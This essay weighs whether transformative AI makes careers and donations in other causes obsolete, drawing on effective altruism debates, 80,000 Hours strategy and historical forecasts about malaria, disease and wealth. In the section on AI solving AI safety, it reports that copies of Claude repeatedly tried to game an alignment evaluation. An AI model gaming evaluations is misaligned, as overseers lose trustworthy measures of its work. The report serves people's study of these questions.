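# Does transformative AI make work on other causes obsolete?

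## What does it mean to say that AI makes other causes obsolete?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing fast, and some people who want to do good with their careers or donations now doubt that any other cause is worth their time. They argue that advanced AI will soon end problems such as malaria and factory farming or make them irrelevant, so years of work on them will achieve little. Most of the debate has taken place within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out how to help others the most with their time and money.

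Suppose a graduate has job offers from a charity that hands out mosquito nets, a group that campaigns for better conditions on chicken farms, and an organisation that works on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. A friend advises her to take the AI safety job. He says that within ten years AI will have eradicated malaria and meat grown without animals will cost less than chicken, so the other two jobs would be a waste of her time.

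Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual tasks people can do. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AGI could arrive years before that transformation if hospitals, farms and governments are slow to adopt it. Estimates of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive are called timelines, and they change. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours at first called AGI by 2030 plausible. In 2026 it changed the wording to "within the next decade" because it had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period a probability above 50%.

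A cause area is a broad problem that people choose to work on, such as global health or animal welfare. A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a project should produce its benefit. For the net charity, the steps are roughly that donors pay for nets, families sleep under them, mosquitoes infect fewer children, and fewer children die. If the friend's prediction is right, this chain breaks near the end, because a net prevents no infections once malaria is gone.

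### Four different claims

The friend's advice could mean several things, each calling for different evidence. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* (Clatterbuck and Muñoz Morán, 2025), a post for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, distinguishes two ways a project can lose out to AI. AI undercuts a project if it reduces the good the project does. AI-focused work outweighs a project if the project still does good but the AI-focused work would do more.

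**AI will solve the problem.** This is what the friend said, and it is a claim about undercutting. In *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Albert (2025) asked why people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, still spend time and money on issues that it will probably settle. Malaria is the usual example. If AI eradicates the disease, nobody will need a charity that distributes bednets. Albert's claim was conditional on the superintelligence sharing human values. A commenter replied that even if AGI were certain to arrive in five years and wipe out all disease, many children would die of malaria in the meantime, and donations could save some of them. A problem that AI will solve later can still be worth working on now, especially with tools that act quickly.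 As a reader of Clatterbuck and Muñoz Morán pointed out, a treated bednet lasts only about three years, so AI would have to transform the situation very soon for a net to be wasted.

**AI will make the problem irrelevant.** On this view, AI changes the world so much that solving the problem no longer matters, even if AI doesn't solve it. In *aaboyles's Shortform*, a forum post, a donor describes once giving high priority to public health and to the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds bednets. The donor then came to expect that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, within years rather than decades. Bednets looked less valuable because most of their returns lie in the future. Albert hopes AI will bring a rescue, the opposite of this forecast, but both views lead away from malaria work. The same donor also saw almost no use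 for small donations to AI safety, so showing that one kind of work has lost its value does not establish that the alternative is worth funding.

**AI will change which work helps.** Work is AI-contingent if its value depends strongly on how and when AI develops, and that value can go up as well as down. Clatterbuck and Muñoz Morán gave an example in reply to a reader. Making it harder to buy the ingredients of biological weapons adds only modest protection today, because the main obstacle for a would-be attacker is knowing how to build the weapon. If AI supplies that knowledge, getting the ingredients becomes the main obstacle, and the same controls are worth much more. The reader doubted that this happens often, arguing that a project chosen without thinking about AI will not usually look much better once AI is considered, and that anyone who thinks otherwise needs a specific argument.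 For the graduate, AI-contingency would change the question from whether to work on farm animals to which farm-animal job to take.

**AI work is worth more.** In this sense, work on other causes can still be effective, but AI-focused work outweighs it. In July 2026, the manager of 80,000 Hours' job board announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* that it would no longer list mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare or climate change, because experienced people could be expected to achieve significantly more in roles that deal with transformative AI. The manager thought such AI quite plausible within five years and quite likely by 2040, and called the moment an "all-hands-on-deck situation". The manager accepted as fair the objection that other causes are more tractable, meaning easier to make progress on, but thought it too weak to offset the urgency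 of AI. The manager also claimed that, with transformative AI close at hand, making the transition go well is the most important thing anyone can do for human health and animal welfare, which would make AI work better even by the standards of those causes.

Undercutting and outweighing can combine. One reader of Clatterbuck and Muñoz Morán suggested that AI might cut the expected value of other work by 50 to 90 percent without destroying it. To use invented numbers, if the cut is 70 percent, the graduate's malaria job that would have done 100 units of good now does 30. If the AI job does 80 units, the cut reverses the ranking, so the choice depends on whether the cut is real. If the AI job does 1,000 units, it is better with or without the cut, so whether AI will cure malaria doesn't affect the choice. If the AI job does 10 units, the malaria job is better either way.

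Another reader made much the same objection to the whole post. Clatterbuck and Muñoz Morán had argued against the view that AI makes other work useless or nearly so, and had explicitly set aside whether AI work is better. The reader said that their rebuttal matters very little if AI work is almost always better. The two replied that they had wanted a question of manageable size. They also doubted that AI work is almost always better, since some large projects on factory farming or climate change could have huge effects in areas where AI may not help much. They refused to replace "useless" with a standard discount on the value of other work, such as 50 percent, because AI can make some problems worse and so make it more valuable to work on them now.

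### How the debate developed

People raised the issue on the forum years before any large organisation changed course. In August 2022 a user called freedomandutility (2022), in *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?*, asked whether people in other fields took forecasts of AGI into account, for instance when deciding whether to donate now or later. Someone who worked on net distributions at the Against Malaria Foundation answered that the forecasts made no difference to the daily work, and that the technologies to follow were vaccines, new insecticides and gene drives (genetic changes that spread through a wild mosquito population). Another commenter thought it right to ignore AGI, because health and animal organisations act as a hedge in case transformative AI never arrives. Cook (2022), in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, argued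 instead that funders of health and animal work should shift some money towards projects that bring benefits immediately, such as pain relief, and away from slow ones such as schooling or animal welfare laws.

The tone was more urgent by January 2025, when *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* (Häberli, 2025) described a divided community. Some members worked on AI safety because they expected transformative AI, while others worked on different causes as if it were not coming. Häberli asked whether current health and animal projects would still work if AI reshaped economies and governments over the next 10 to 15 years, and thought that projects that wouldn't were unlikely to be the best use of resources. He wanted every field to build AI into its theory of change, rather than everyone to move into AI safety, so his post is mainly an argument about AI-contingency.

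One of the replies came from a first-year university student in much the same position as the graduate with three offers. The student put the chance of transformative AI at 25 percent by 2040 and 50 percent by 2060. The student thought that rushing through a degree to compete for a job at an AI laboratory would be right if the technology came within five years, but would leave them with shallow skills and little experience if it came later. They preferred to bet on the later date and accept losing a quarter of their possible impact.

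80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as the top problem since 2016 but kept researching and promoting careers in many fields. In April 2025 it announced that it would focus its active effort on helping people make the transition to AGI go well, and would do little or no research on careers in unrelated cause areas. Its main reasons were that AGI might arrive much sooner than most of its staff had expected five years earlier, and that the chance to influence it was greatest before laws and norms had settled. It acknowledged that the change might not work out and that the areas it was leaving would become more neglected.

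Forum readers objected when 80,000 Hours posted the announcement there. A critic who worked on AI full-time argued that an organisation that attracts people through a general wish to do good should not commit to one cause. The critic cited a survey in which about 30 percent of effective altruists said they would not have become involved if the movement had not focused on their top cause. A new member of staff replied that organisations should act on what they believe, but conceded that the change could be a mistake, since 80,000 Hours might have misjudged the size of the risk or the damage to the community. Much of the dispute was about what a central organisation should promote, which someone choosing a job can set aside.

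In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, published in October, MacAskill (2025), a philosopher and one of the movement's founders, saw some people treating effective altruism as a fading movement that AI safety would replace, and others wanting to return to global health and animal welfare. He proposed a "third way", in which the movement would take on the whole task of making the transition to a society with AGI go well. This agenda keeps global health, factory farming, AI safety and pandemic prevention, and adds neglected subjects such as the welfare of AI systems, the use of AI to stage coups, AI-driven persuasion and the governance of space. MacAskill suggested that perhaps 15 percent of people in the movement should work outside the classic causes for now, rising to 30 percent or more.

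MacAskill also objected to treating AI as one cause among several. He prefers to see it as a set of predictions about the world that are relevant to nearly everything a person might care about. Someone working in global development, for example, would ask how the AI transition could benefit the poorest people. He admitted that his case looks weak to anyone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, because reducing that risk would then take priority over everything else. The new fields also don't yet have enough organisations to employ many people.

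In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Conrad (2026) addressed people who had stayed in the older causes. In August 2026, Conrad, who funds work on alternatives to meat, put the chance of AGI or transformative AI within one to six years at 50 percent or more. Conrad said grantmakers outside AI were mostly still acting as if nothing of the kind were coming. A commenter found it odd to accept such short timelines without considering funding AI work instead. Conrad agreed, and explained that the advice was for people who had already decided not to switch.

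### What 80,000 Hours now recommends

80,000 Hours kept the older causes in its ranking of the world's most pressing problems after it changed focus. According to Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026), the January 2026 list ranked power-seeking AI systems first, extreme concentration of power second and engineered pandemics third. Fourth was a group of emerging challenges, most of them related to AI, such as the moral status of digital minds. Great power conflict was fifth, factory farming sixth, wild animal suffering seventh, global health eighth and climate change ninth.

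In July 2026 the menu on 80,000 Hours' website still named factory farming, global health and climate change among its core problems. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), the organisation described even the problems near the bottom of its list as hugely more pressing than the vast majority of problems people work on.

80,000 Hours says it is "no longer actively investigating" issues unrelated to the transformative effects of advanced AI, and warns that its views on them will go out of date. Based on earlier research, it still tends to think that people can often achieve more by working on factory farming than on global health or climate change. It recommends that readers who prefer one of these problems look for angles related to AI. For example, someone who cares about factory farming might ask how to make AI more likely to shrink the problem, and whether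 AGI in five years would make it larger or smaller.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that its ranking depends heavily on assumptions, including that AGI may come soon and have lasting effects, that future generations matter, and that uncertain attempts to prevent catastrophe are worth making. Without these assumptions, factory farming and global health would rank higher, and global health might rank first for someone who also gave animals no moral weight. But if AGI could arrive by 2030, AI would keep its place even for someone who cared only about people alive today, because it threatens them too. The organisation also doesn't want everyone to work on its top problem. It thinks a person may have 100 times the impact in a job that suits them better, which can outweigh a difference in ranking.

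The graduate could find her first two offers on the 80,000 Hours job board, which still lists junior posts in global health and animal welfare. 80,000 Hours values these posts mainly as training and hopes that the people who take them will later move to work on transformative AI.

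## How does the argument run, and which steps are weakest?

People who think AI makes other causes obsolete often combine the hope that it will solve every problem with the fear that it will kill everyone. The result is a dilemma in which work on malaria or chicken farms achieves little whichever way things go:

1. Transformative AI will arrive soon.
2. It will go either very well or very badly.
3. If it goes well, AI will solve the problems that other causes work on.
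4. If it goes badly, nothing that other causes have achieved will matter.
5. So only work on AI matters.

In *EA and AI safety schism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who had moved into AI safety wrote that an AI better than humans at everything "either kills us all or solves all problems". This seemed to imply that only AI matters, even to people who care only about the near future. A few lines later the writer softened this conclusion, calling AI by far the most influential thing in their lifetime.

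Even if the first four statements are true, the fifth follows only if people can influence how AI turns out. A commenter on Albert's post doubted that one more dollar or hour spent on AGI would affect it, and preferred to spend the money on something like global health. Albert called this fair and had no good answer for the average effective altruist, beyond suggesting career changes such as a move into AI policy.

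Clatterbuck and Muñoz Morán, in their July 2025 post for Rethink Priorities, found a common form behind this dilemma and behind the advice to wait until AI has changed the world:

1. The value of the future passes through the AI transition, the period in which transformative AI arrives and spreads. Other causes have no significant effect of their own on the future.
2. If so, the only effective thing to do is to make the transition go well.
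3. Only direct work on AI, such as safety research, makes the transition go well.
4. So only direct work on AI is effective.

They admitted that this wording is too strong, since someone can rank AI first without thinking other work is useless. But the general form is harder to refute than the dilemma in one respect. It doesn't require the outcome to be wonderful or terrible, because a mediocre future could also depend entirely on how the transition went.

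### Will the change come soon and all at once?

A commenter on Albert's post cited a 2023 survey in which AI experts gave even odds that AI could do every human task by 2047, but that all human jobs would be automated only by 2116. These forecasts are old, and nobody is sure why the experts answered two similar questions so differently. Still, someone who accepts the earlier date for AGI need not expect the world to change completely in the same year.

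Clatterbuck and Muñoz Morán think of the AI revolution as many events spread over time and across countries. Their example is a study of how to build health systems in a poor country. If AI overturns everything next year, the study is probably useless, but if the change takes 20 years, the study could do a lot of good first.

Dickens (2026), in *The future will be weirder than that*, expects a much faster break. If superhuman AI works 100 times faster than people, it could produce 500 years of technological development in about five. Dickens sees only two plausible futures. Either AI progress slows down, or superintelligence makes the world so strange that nobody can sensibly ask how it will affect today's farms. But in the comments, Dickens agreed that AGI might not come soon and that it is worth planning for a world without it. Dickens objected to people who expect AI to revolutionise technology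 while the rest of society stays the same.

### Must it go very well or very badly?

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue against a principle suggested by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that people who want to do good impartially should simply maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. They examine the idea that the future will be worth either almost nothing or close to some very high amount. If that is true, the principle makes sense, because nobody could do much to improve a future that avoids catastrophe.

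One argument for a binary outcome is that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is nearly ideal. MacAskill and Assadi answer with the example of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments at all. Another argument is that value has an upper limit, so many pleasant futures count as nearly perfect. But different groups might divide up the world's resources, and later whole star systems, and some might use their share to cause harm, so the total value could fall anywhere between excellent and terrible.

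They also give a formula that separates two ways of improving the future. Let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K the value of the future if people do avoid it. An action that changes P from P₀ to P₁ and K from K₀ to K₁ adds

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The term before the plus sign comes from making catastrophe less likely, and the term after it comes from making the surviving world better or worse. In one of their examples, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction through bioterrorism from 1 percent to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make the future permanently 5 percent worse. If the future is worth 100 units, the lower risk adds 1 unit and the authoritarian rule subtracts 5, for a net loss of 4. Someone who looked only at the risk of extinction would still choose the world government.

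This is a good reason to reject the claim that the outcome is binary, but it does little to support funding bednets. MacAskill and Assadi worry mainly about lock-in, in which a law, a value or a power structure becomes very hard to change later. Their examples include the goals developers give the first AGI systems, the legal status of digital minds and the rules for claiming resources in space. A reader they persuade might do a wider range of AI-related work without returning to work on malaria. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post named after Bostrom's principle, added that the principle may still be a useful rule of thumb even if its strict form is false.

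### Would a good outcome solve everything else?

Transformative AI might make work in some fields obsolete. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept that if AI soon makes drug discovery much faster, searching for new drugs by hand today will make a difference only until that AI arrives.

Clatterbuck and Muñoz Morán think that people who say AI will solve a problem should explain how. Speeding up most steps helps little if another step, the bottleneck, limits progress, and more intelligence may not remove that bottleneck. For instance, scientists have already developed very effective treatments for HIV, but political changes in the United States have taken away the money and infrastructure that delivered them. Clatterbuck and Muñoz Morán cite an estimate that political failure like this will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030.

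They propose a tentative test of whether AI could solve a problem without much human help. It consists of four questions:

- **How many kinds of progress does success require?** A project may need innovation, lower costs, new laws, political support and a change in culture. The more of these it needs, and the more independent they are of one another, the less likely AI is to solve the problem alone.
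- **Is AI good at each of them?** They are most confident about innovation, especially where AI can search through many options and has a clear measure of success. They expect it to help with costs too, but are much less sure about politics and culture.
- **Do opponents also gain from AI?** No industry profits from making malaria harder to treat, so AI should mostly help there. Chicken companies, on the other hand, can use AI as easily as the people who campaign against them. *How could AI affect different animal advocacy interventions* lists this symmetry among the patterns that recur across many kinds of advocacy.
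- **How soon does the project pay off?** A project that helps this year has less to fear from AI than one that helps in 20 years, unless the slower project also changes how AI develops.

Suppose the graduate gets a fourth offer, from a group that wants to end the sale of lead paint in a country where most house paint still contains lead. The example and the judgements in the table are invented.

| What the group needs | Can AI supply it? | Do the makers of lead paint gain from AI too? |
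|---|---|---|
| A lead-free recipe that suits the climate | Very likely | Hardly |
| A price no higher than that of lead paint | Probably | Yes, their costs fall as well |
| A ban that inspectors enforce | Partly: AI can draft the law, but someone has to visit the shops | Yes, in finding loopholes |
| A majority in parliament | Unclear | Yes, in lobbying |
| Painters and families who trust the new paint | Unclear | Yes, in advertising |

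If the group has jobs for a chemist and a campaigner, AI threatens the chemist's contribution more. The campaigner's contribution depends partly on how soon AI transforms the country. If that happens in two years and the ban would take three to pass, the campaign probably comes too late. If it takes ten years, the ban protects seven years' worth of newly painted homes before then.

Suppose AI has a 95 percent chance of supplying the recipe, 90 percent for the price, 70 percent for the enforced ban, 50 percent for the majority and 60 percent for public trust. If these chances are independent, AI has only about an 18 percent chance of supplying all five. But an AI able to win over parliament could probably do everything else too, so the chance of supplying all five could be as high as 50 percent, the lowest of the five figures.

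Dickens in effect replies to such arguments that the technical and political obstacles will fall together. Animal advocates often say that AI will make cultivated meat (meat grown from animal cells without raising and slaughtering animals) cheap, but that regulation will still hold it back. Dickens sees no reason why the politics of 2026 should have any force once AGI exists, because AGI would be better than people at campaigning and policy as well as science. This objection exposes a real weakness in a test that treats laws and technology as separate. Yet Dickens also calls it an open problem to describe a world after AGI in which current law still applies. If nobody can say what will replace today's laws, we can't be confident that the replacement will favour the campaigners.

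The test has other limits. Clatterbuck and Muñoz Morán warn against judging future AI by what today's systems do well, since language models have already done several things that people predicted they never could. A high score also doesn't show that human effort will succeed. For example, if AI can't win a majority in parliament, the paint campaigners might not be able to either.

### Would AI also solve AI?

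If superintelligence will do everyone's work better than they can, it should also do the work of AI safety researchers better. Clatterbuck and Muñoz Morán use this to show that the hope that AI will solve a problem isn't by itself a reason to favour AI causes over others. Albert, who partly agrees, doesn't believe human labour can soon solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, and wants AI systems to do the research.

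Companies have started to try this. In one experiment, Anthropic asked its AI model Claude to find good ways to use weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine copies of Claude far outperformed the human researchers and reached a nearly perfect score in five days. But the winning method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to a model it sells, and the copies repeatedly tried to game the evaluation.

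In August 2026 Anthropic followed up with *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, for which Claude autonomously trained models to reduce common failures such as deception and flattery. The full report, *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), explains that these tasks are comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works. Where only people can judge the results, an automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed.

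So AI already undercuts some AI safety work, especially work with a clear score. A defender of the dilemma can reply that alignment has to come first, because nobody should trust a misaligned AI to solve anything, including alignment. That is a good reason to treat alignment as special, but it doesn't cover AI work in general. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a sceptic who would leave every challenge except alignment to aligned superintelligence, including who holds power and how countries share out space. They agree about a few late-arriving technologies, such as nanotechnology, but give several reasons not to wait on the rest:

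- Some problems arrive before AI can solve them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control the superintelligence that came later.
- Some opportunities close early. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything, so they could agree now to share. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to.
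- Some work takes years, such as negotiating a treaty, training officials or replacing a leader.

These reasons also apply outside AI. A child who will die of malaria next year will die before the solution arrives, and a country that must train nurses before it can use a new vaccine faces a delay that better science won't remove. Anyone who uses these reasons to defend work on AI policy has to accept them for other causes when the facts are similar.

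### How much does the risk of extinction take away?

Clatterbuck and Muñoz Morán compare AI with nuclear war. A worldwide nuclear war would also wipe out most of what people achieve today, but few conclude that everyone should work on preventing one. Clatterbuck and Muñoz Morán quote the philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons and 1 in 10 from AI, though he has since adjusted the figures slightly. The higher estimate is a stronger reason to work on AI, but it leaves a 90 percent chance that other work keeps its value.

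If a catastrophe would destroy all later benefits and leave earlier ones alone, a project's expected value (its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability) is B + (1 − p) × A. Here B is the good the project does before the date of the possible catastrophe, A is the good it would do afterwards, and p is the chance of catastrophe. The table applies this formula to two invented projects that would each do 100 units of good without a catastrophe.

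| Chance of catastrophe | Project with all its benefits afterwards | Project with 30 units before and 70 after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 93 |
| 50% | 50 | 65 |
| 90% | 10 | 37 |
| 99% | 1 | about 31 |

A 10 percent risk of extinction from AI removes at most 10 percent of a project's expected value. Extinction risk alone makes other work nearly worthless only if extinction is almost certain and the work helps nobody before then. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and still calls other work useless must therefore believe that AI will solve the problems this work addresses in nearly all of the other 90 percent of cases.

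The benefits of a donation may arrive long after a charity spends the money. A child saved by a bednet could live for decades, but a catastrophe in ten years would take away most of that time, which is why the donor in the previous section gave up on bednets. In the discussion of *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, a contributor drew nearly the opposite lesson for people who think extinction is at least 99 percent likely. They could fund alignment research or a ban on AI development, or they could accept death and give to charities that help people soon. Such charities look better to them because they expect hardly any long-term future for other projects to improve.

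A catastrophe might also leave people and animals alive under permanent tyranny, or greatly expand factory farming. Clatterbuck and Muñoz Morán point out that work to prevent those outcomes becomes more valuable as they become more likely. Some pessimists think nobody can build AGI safely. A commenter on *EA and AI safety schism* noted that such people should try to stop AGI and to improve the futures in which it never arrives, where there would be no superintelligence to cure malaria.

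### Is direct AI work the only work that helps?

This is the weakest step in the general form of the argument. Clatterbuck and Muñoz Morán give several examples of work in other fields that could improve the AI transition. Research on what animals feel could enter AI training data, and advocates could persuade the people who control AI to consider animals. Biosecurity groups build systems for detecting diseases and cooperating across borders, which might also help in an AI emergency. More speculatively, progress on climate change or access to resources might ease tensions between countries competing over AI.

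These links vary greatly in strength. Advocates who persuade an AI company to change how it trains its models affect the transition directly, whereas better harvests would affect it only by making countries richer, then calmer, and then more careful with AI. Clatterbuck and Muñoz Morán don't claim that such projects are the best way to improve the transition. Even for animals, where the links are fairly direct, there may be little to act on yet. Vaintrob and West spent about two days on the question for *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (2025) and tentatively concluded that the field should not change radically for now. They found some ideas promising but thought they needed more research before anyone acted on them.

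A defender could widen "AI work" to include anything that improves the transition. The claim that only AI work helps would then be true by definition, but it would no longer be a reason to leave animal welfare for a job in AI safety, because some animal advocacy would count as AI work. MacAskill similarly widens the category by proposing work beyond traditional AI safety, on subjects such as the character of AI systems.

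Direct AI work can also do harm. Clatterbuck and Muñoz Morán note that people worried about AI risk founded and funded some of the companies that have sped up AI development. If AI is as unpredictable as the argument assumes, it is also hard to know which AI projects will help.

Some people who accept short timelines reply that AI work still matters more than work on other causes. One reader of Clatterbuck and Muñoz Morán worried that people would use the pair's objections to justify making only small changes to what they already do. The reader would find it surprising if the most important causes were much the same whether or not AGI was close. Clatterbuck and Muñoz Morán acknowledged that risk and said they had not worked out which causes would remain important if timelines are short.

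## What happened when earlier technologies were expected to end humanitarian problems?

People expected new technologies to end disease, hunger and poverty long before anyone expected AI to do so, and some of their forecasts are old enough to check.

| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Maynard Keynes, economist, 1930 | Advanced countries become four to eight times richer, and the struggle for subsistence ends or nearly ends | 2030 | Britain was five times richer by 2011, but about 800 million people worldwide are still extremely poor |
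| Winston Churchill, politician, 1931 | People grow chicken breasts and wings without the chicken | 1981 | Nobody was selling such meat by then |
| Bertrand Russell, philosopher, 1950 | Human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government | 2000 | None of these happened |
| A regional director of UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, 1955 | Spraying campaigns eradicate malaria | Seven or eight years after a campaign starts | Some countries succeeded, but malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024 |
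| World Health Organization (WHO), 1967 | Vaccination campaigns eradicate smallpox | Ten years | The last natural case occurred in October 1977 |
| Macfarlane Burnet and David White, microbiologists, 1972 | The future of infectious disease will be "very dull" | No date | Doctors described the first AIDS cases in 1981 |

The malaria forecast is the closest parallel to today's debate, because the technology was a real breakthrough and led governments to change their plans.

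### DDT and malaria

In the 1930s, health workers killed mosquitoes by spraying the inside walls of houses every week with pyrethrum, a plant extract. The insecticide DDT, which came into use during the Second World War, needed only one or two applications a year. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) explains that less frequent spraying made it possible to protect large rural areas, and that in early programmes malaria did not always return when spraying stopped. In 1955 WHO's member states approved a worldwide eradication campaign.

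DDT greatly reduced malaria in many places. According to *The importance of vector control*, the United States began a national eradication programme in 1947, and by 1949 malaria was no longer a significant public health problem there. *Global Fight against Malaria* reports that cases in India fell from 75 million to a few thousand within a few years, and *Short History of Malaria and Its Eradication in Italy* reports that cases in Brazil fell from 6 million to 37,000.

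But the campaign left out most of sub-Saharan Africa, which its planners considered "not ready". *Malaria eradication in Mexico* reports that the excluded countries had about 90 percent of the world's malaria cases and deaths. Malaria also came back in some countries that had nearly eliminated it. In 1969 WHO's member states accepted that eradication was not feasible everywhere in the short term, and returned to the more modest aim of control. *The Global Health System* credits the campaign with considerable success in 25 countries, most of them relatively rich or islands.

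The campaign to eradicate malaria failed partly because mosquitoes became resistant to DDT. Resistance had appeared in Greece by 1951, and supporters of the campaign argued that the world had to act before it lost its best tool against the disease. The United States, which supplied more than 85 percent of the campaign's special fund, also stopped contributing in 1963. Many countries lacked a health service that could find the last few infections after the spraying ended. Even in Sri Lanka, which had been a model for training malaria specialists, officials did not react to four years of worsening figures before an epidemic broke out in 1968.

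Confidence that malaria would soon be eradicated made the failure worse. Nájera and colleagues write that the planners assumed they already knew everything they needed to know. They treated further research as unnecessary, gave up older methods such as draining marshes, and handed the work to newly trained staff because experienced malaria scientists kept adapting the plan to local conditions. One of those scientists later wrote that the expected end of the disease had "removed the necessity for training scientists in malariology". Research revived in the late 1960s largely because the US army needed new drugs for the Vietnam war. After WHO gave up on rapid eradication, donors lost interest and gave less than $20 million a year for malaria control from 1975 to 1994.

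Whether someone should have chosen to work on malaria in 1947 depended on where they would be working. In Alabama, DDT was about to make most of the work unnecessary. In India, DDT nearly eliminated the need for it, but severe epidemics followed in the 1970s. In most of tropical Africa, malaria would have remained unsolved for the rest of the career of someone who left the field because they expected DDT to solve it soon.

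Malaria control work done before DDT arrived often became more useful afterwards. Nájera and colleagues found that most of the reduction in malaria's range happened where good control programmes already existed, and that a long history of such work may be a prerequisite for eliminating the disease. A country with rural clinics and trained staff could follow up the cases that spraying missed. But the countries that succeeded also tended to have less malaria to begin with, so their earlier work may not fully explain their success.

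Health workers now have much better tools but still have trouble getting them to people. WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) estimates that newer nets, vaccines and other measures prevented a million deaths in 2024. Donors and governments spent $3.9 billion on malaria that year, less than half the $9.3 billion WHO's strategy called for in 2025. In Namibia, the previous round of indoor spraying reached about 40 percent of targeted households, compared with a recommended 85 percent, according to Xinhua's *Malaria kills 122 in Namibia as cases top 122,000* (2026). The health ministry blamed low participation by households.

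Malaria control has also had successes. WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026) reports that malaria was endemic in 80 countries in 2024, down from 108 in 2000. allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026) reports that malaria deaths there fell by 44 percent in one year. Malaria Consortium, a charity that works in the country, credits the combined efforts of everyone involved in malaria control.

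### The supposed end of infectious disease

Antibiotics and new vaccines made many doctors think infectious diseases were nearly finished. The most famous statement of this belief, that it was time to "close the book on infectious diseases", has long been falsely attributed to William Stewart, the US Surgeon General from 1965 to 1969. Spellberg and Taylor-Blake (2013), in *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart*, searched newspapers, medical literature and congressional records and found no source for the quotation. They traced it to a 1989 conference that Stewart did not attend. A bestselling book cites a 1967 speech for it, but in that speech Stewart said that "warning flags are still flying". Scholars have gone on repeating the misquotation, as in *Infectious disease emergence and global change*.

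People did believe that infectious disease was nearly over, and Spellberg and Taylor-Blake list verifiable examples from 1948 to the mid-1980s. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, the Nobel laureate Burnet wrote in his autobiography that the era of infectious disease was essentially over and that only mopping up remained. Burnet and White were more careful in the "very dull" forecast, which *Emerging infectious diseases* quotes. They assumed that no major catastrophe would occur and acknowledged that a dangerous new disease might emerge unexpectedly, though they thought this unlikely because nothing of the kind had happened in the previous fifty years.

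Streptomycin and other drugs had made tuberculosis curable, but a new disease, HIV, helped to revive it. More than 40 million people were living with HIV in 2024, according to *From Thomas Mann to John Green*.

This episode produced career advice much like the advice people now give about AI. In *ASHE careers*, the epidemiologist David Weber recalls telling Brian MacMahon, who headed Harvard's epidemiology department, that he wanted to study infectious diseases. MacMahon called it a bad idea and said people should only read about such diseases in history books. Weber ignored him and had a long career in the field. Weber was recalling a conversation from decades earlier, and people who took similar advice and did well in other fields have less reason to tell their stories.

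MacMahon's advice may have been right even though his reason for it was wrong. He studied cancer, and by the 1960s chronic diseases were killing far more Americans than infections were. Stewart therefore moved the US Public Health Service's attention towards chronic disease, but he insisted that infections would always need vigilance. Spellberg and Taylor-Blake think it would have been irresponsible not to make the change. In the terms used earlier, Stewart thought that work on chronic disease outweighed work on infections in the United States, while the people who wanted to close the book thought that antibiotics and vaccines had undercut work on infections everywhere. HIV proved those people wrong, but it did not show that Stewart had chosen the wrong priority.

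### Forecasts about wealth, food and the bomb

Keynes made his forecast in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), during an economic slump. He reasoned that capital growing by 2 percent a year would increase about sevenfold in a century, and that improving technology would add to what people could produce with it. He concluded that the economic problem, the struggle for subsistence, might be over or nearly over within a hundred years if there were no important wars and no important growth in population. People would then need to work only about 15 hours a week, mainly to keep themselves content.

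Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, compared Keynes's prediction with what happened in Britain. By 2011, output per person was a little over five times its 1931 level, despite a world war. Working men still averaged about 35 hours a week, counting holidays, down from 48. But they lived longer and spent many more years in retirement. A 20-year-old man in 2011 could expect 58 percent more time for leisure and housework over his lifetime than one in 1931, which Crafts thinks is more than Keynes would have predicted.

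Keynes's forecast was much less useful for people outside the rich countries. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the world's poorest 800 million people earn about $1,000 a year each. Doubling their incomes would take roughly $800 billion a year, before the cost of delivering the money. All countries together spend less than $200 billion a year on overseas aid, while the United States alone spends $1.7 trillion on welfare. Enough wealth exists to do this, but its owners spend it on other things. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* says that the well-off in rich countries took most of the gains in productivity after the 1980s. Keynes expected that seeking money for others would remain reasonable after people had enough for themselves.

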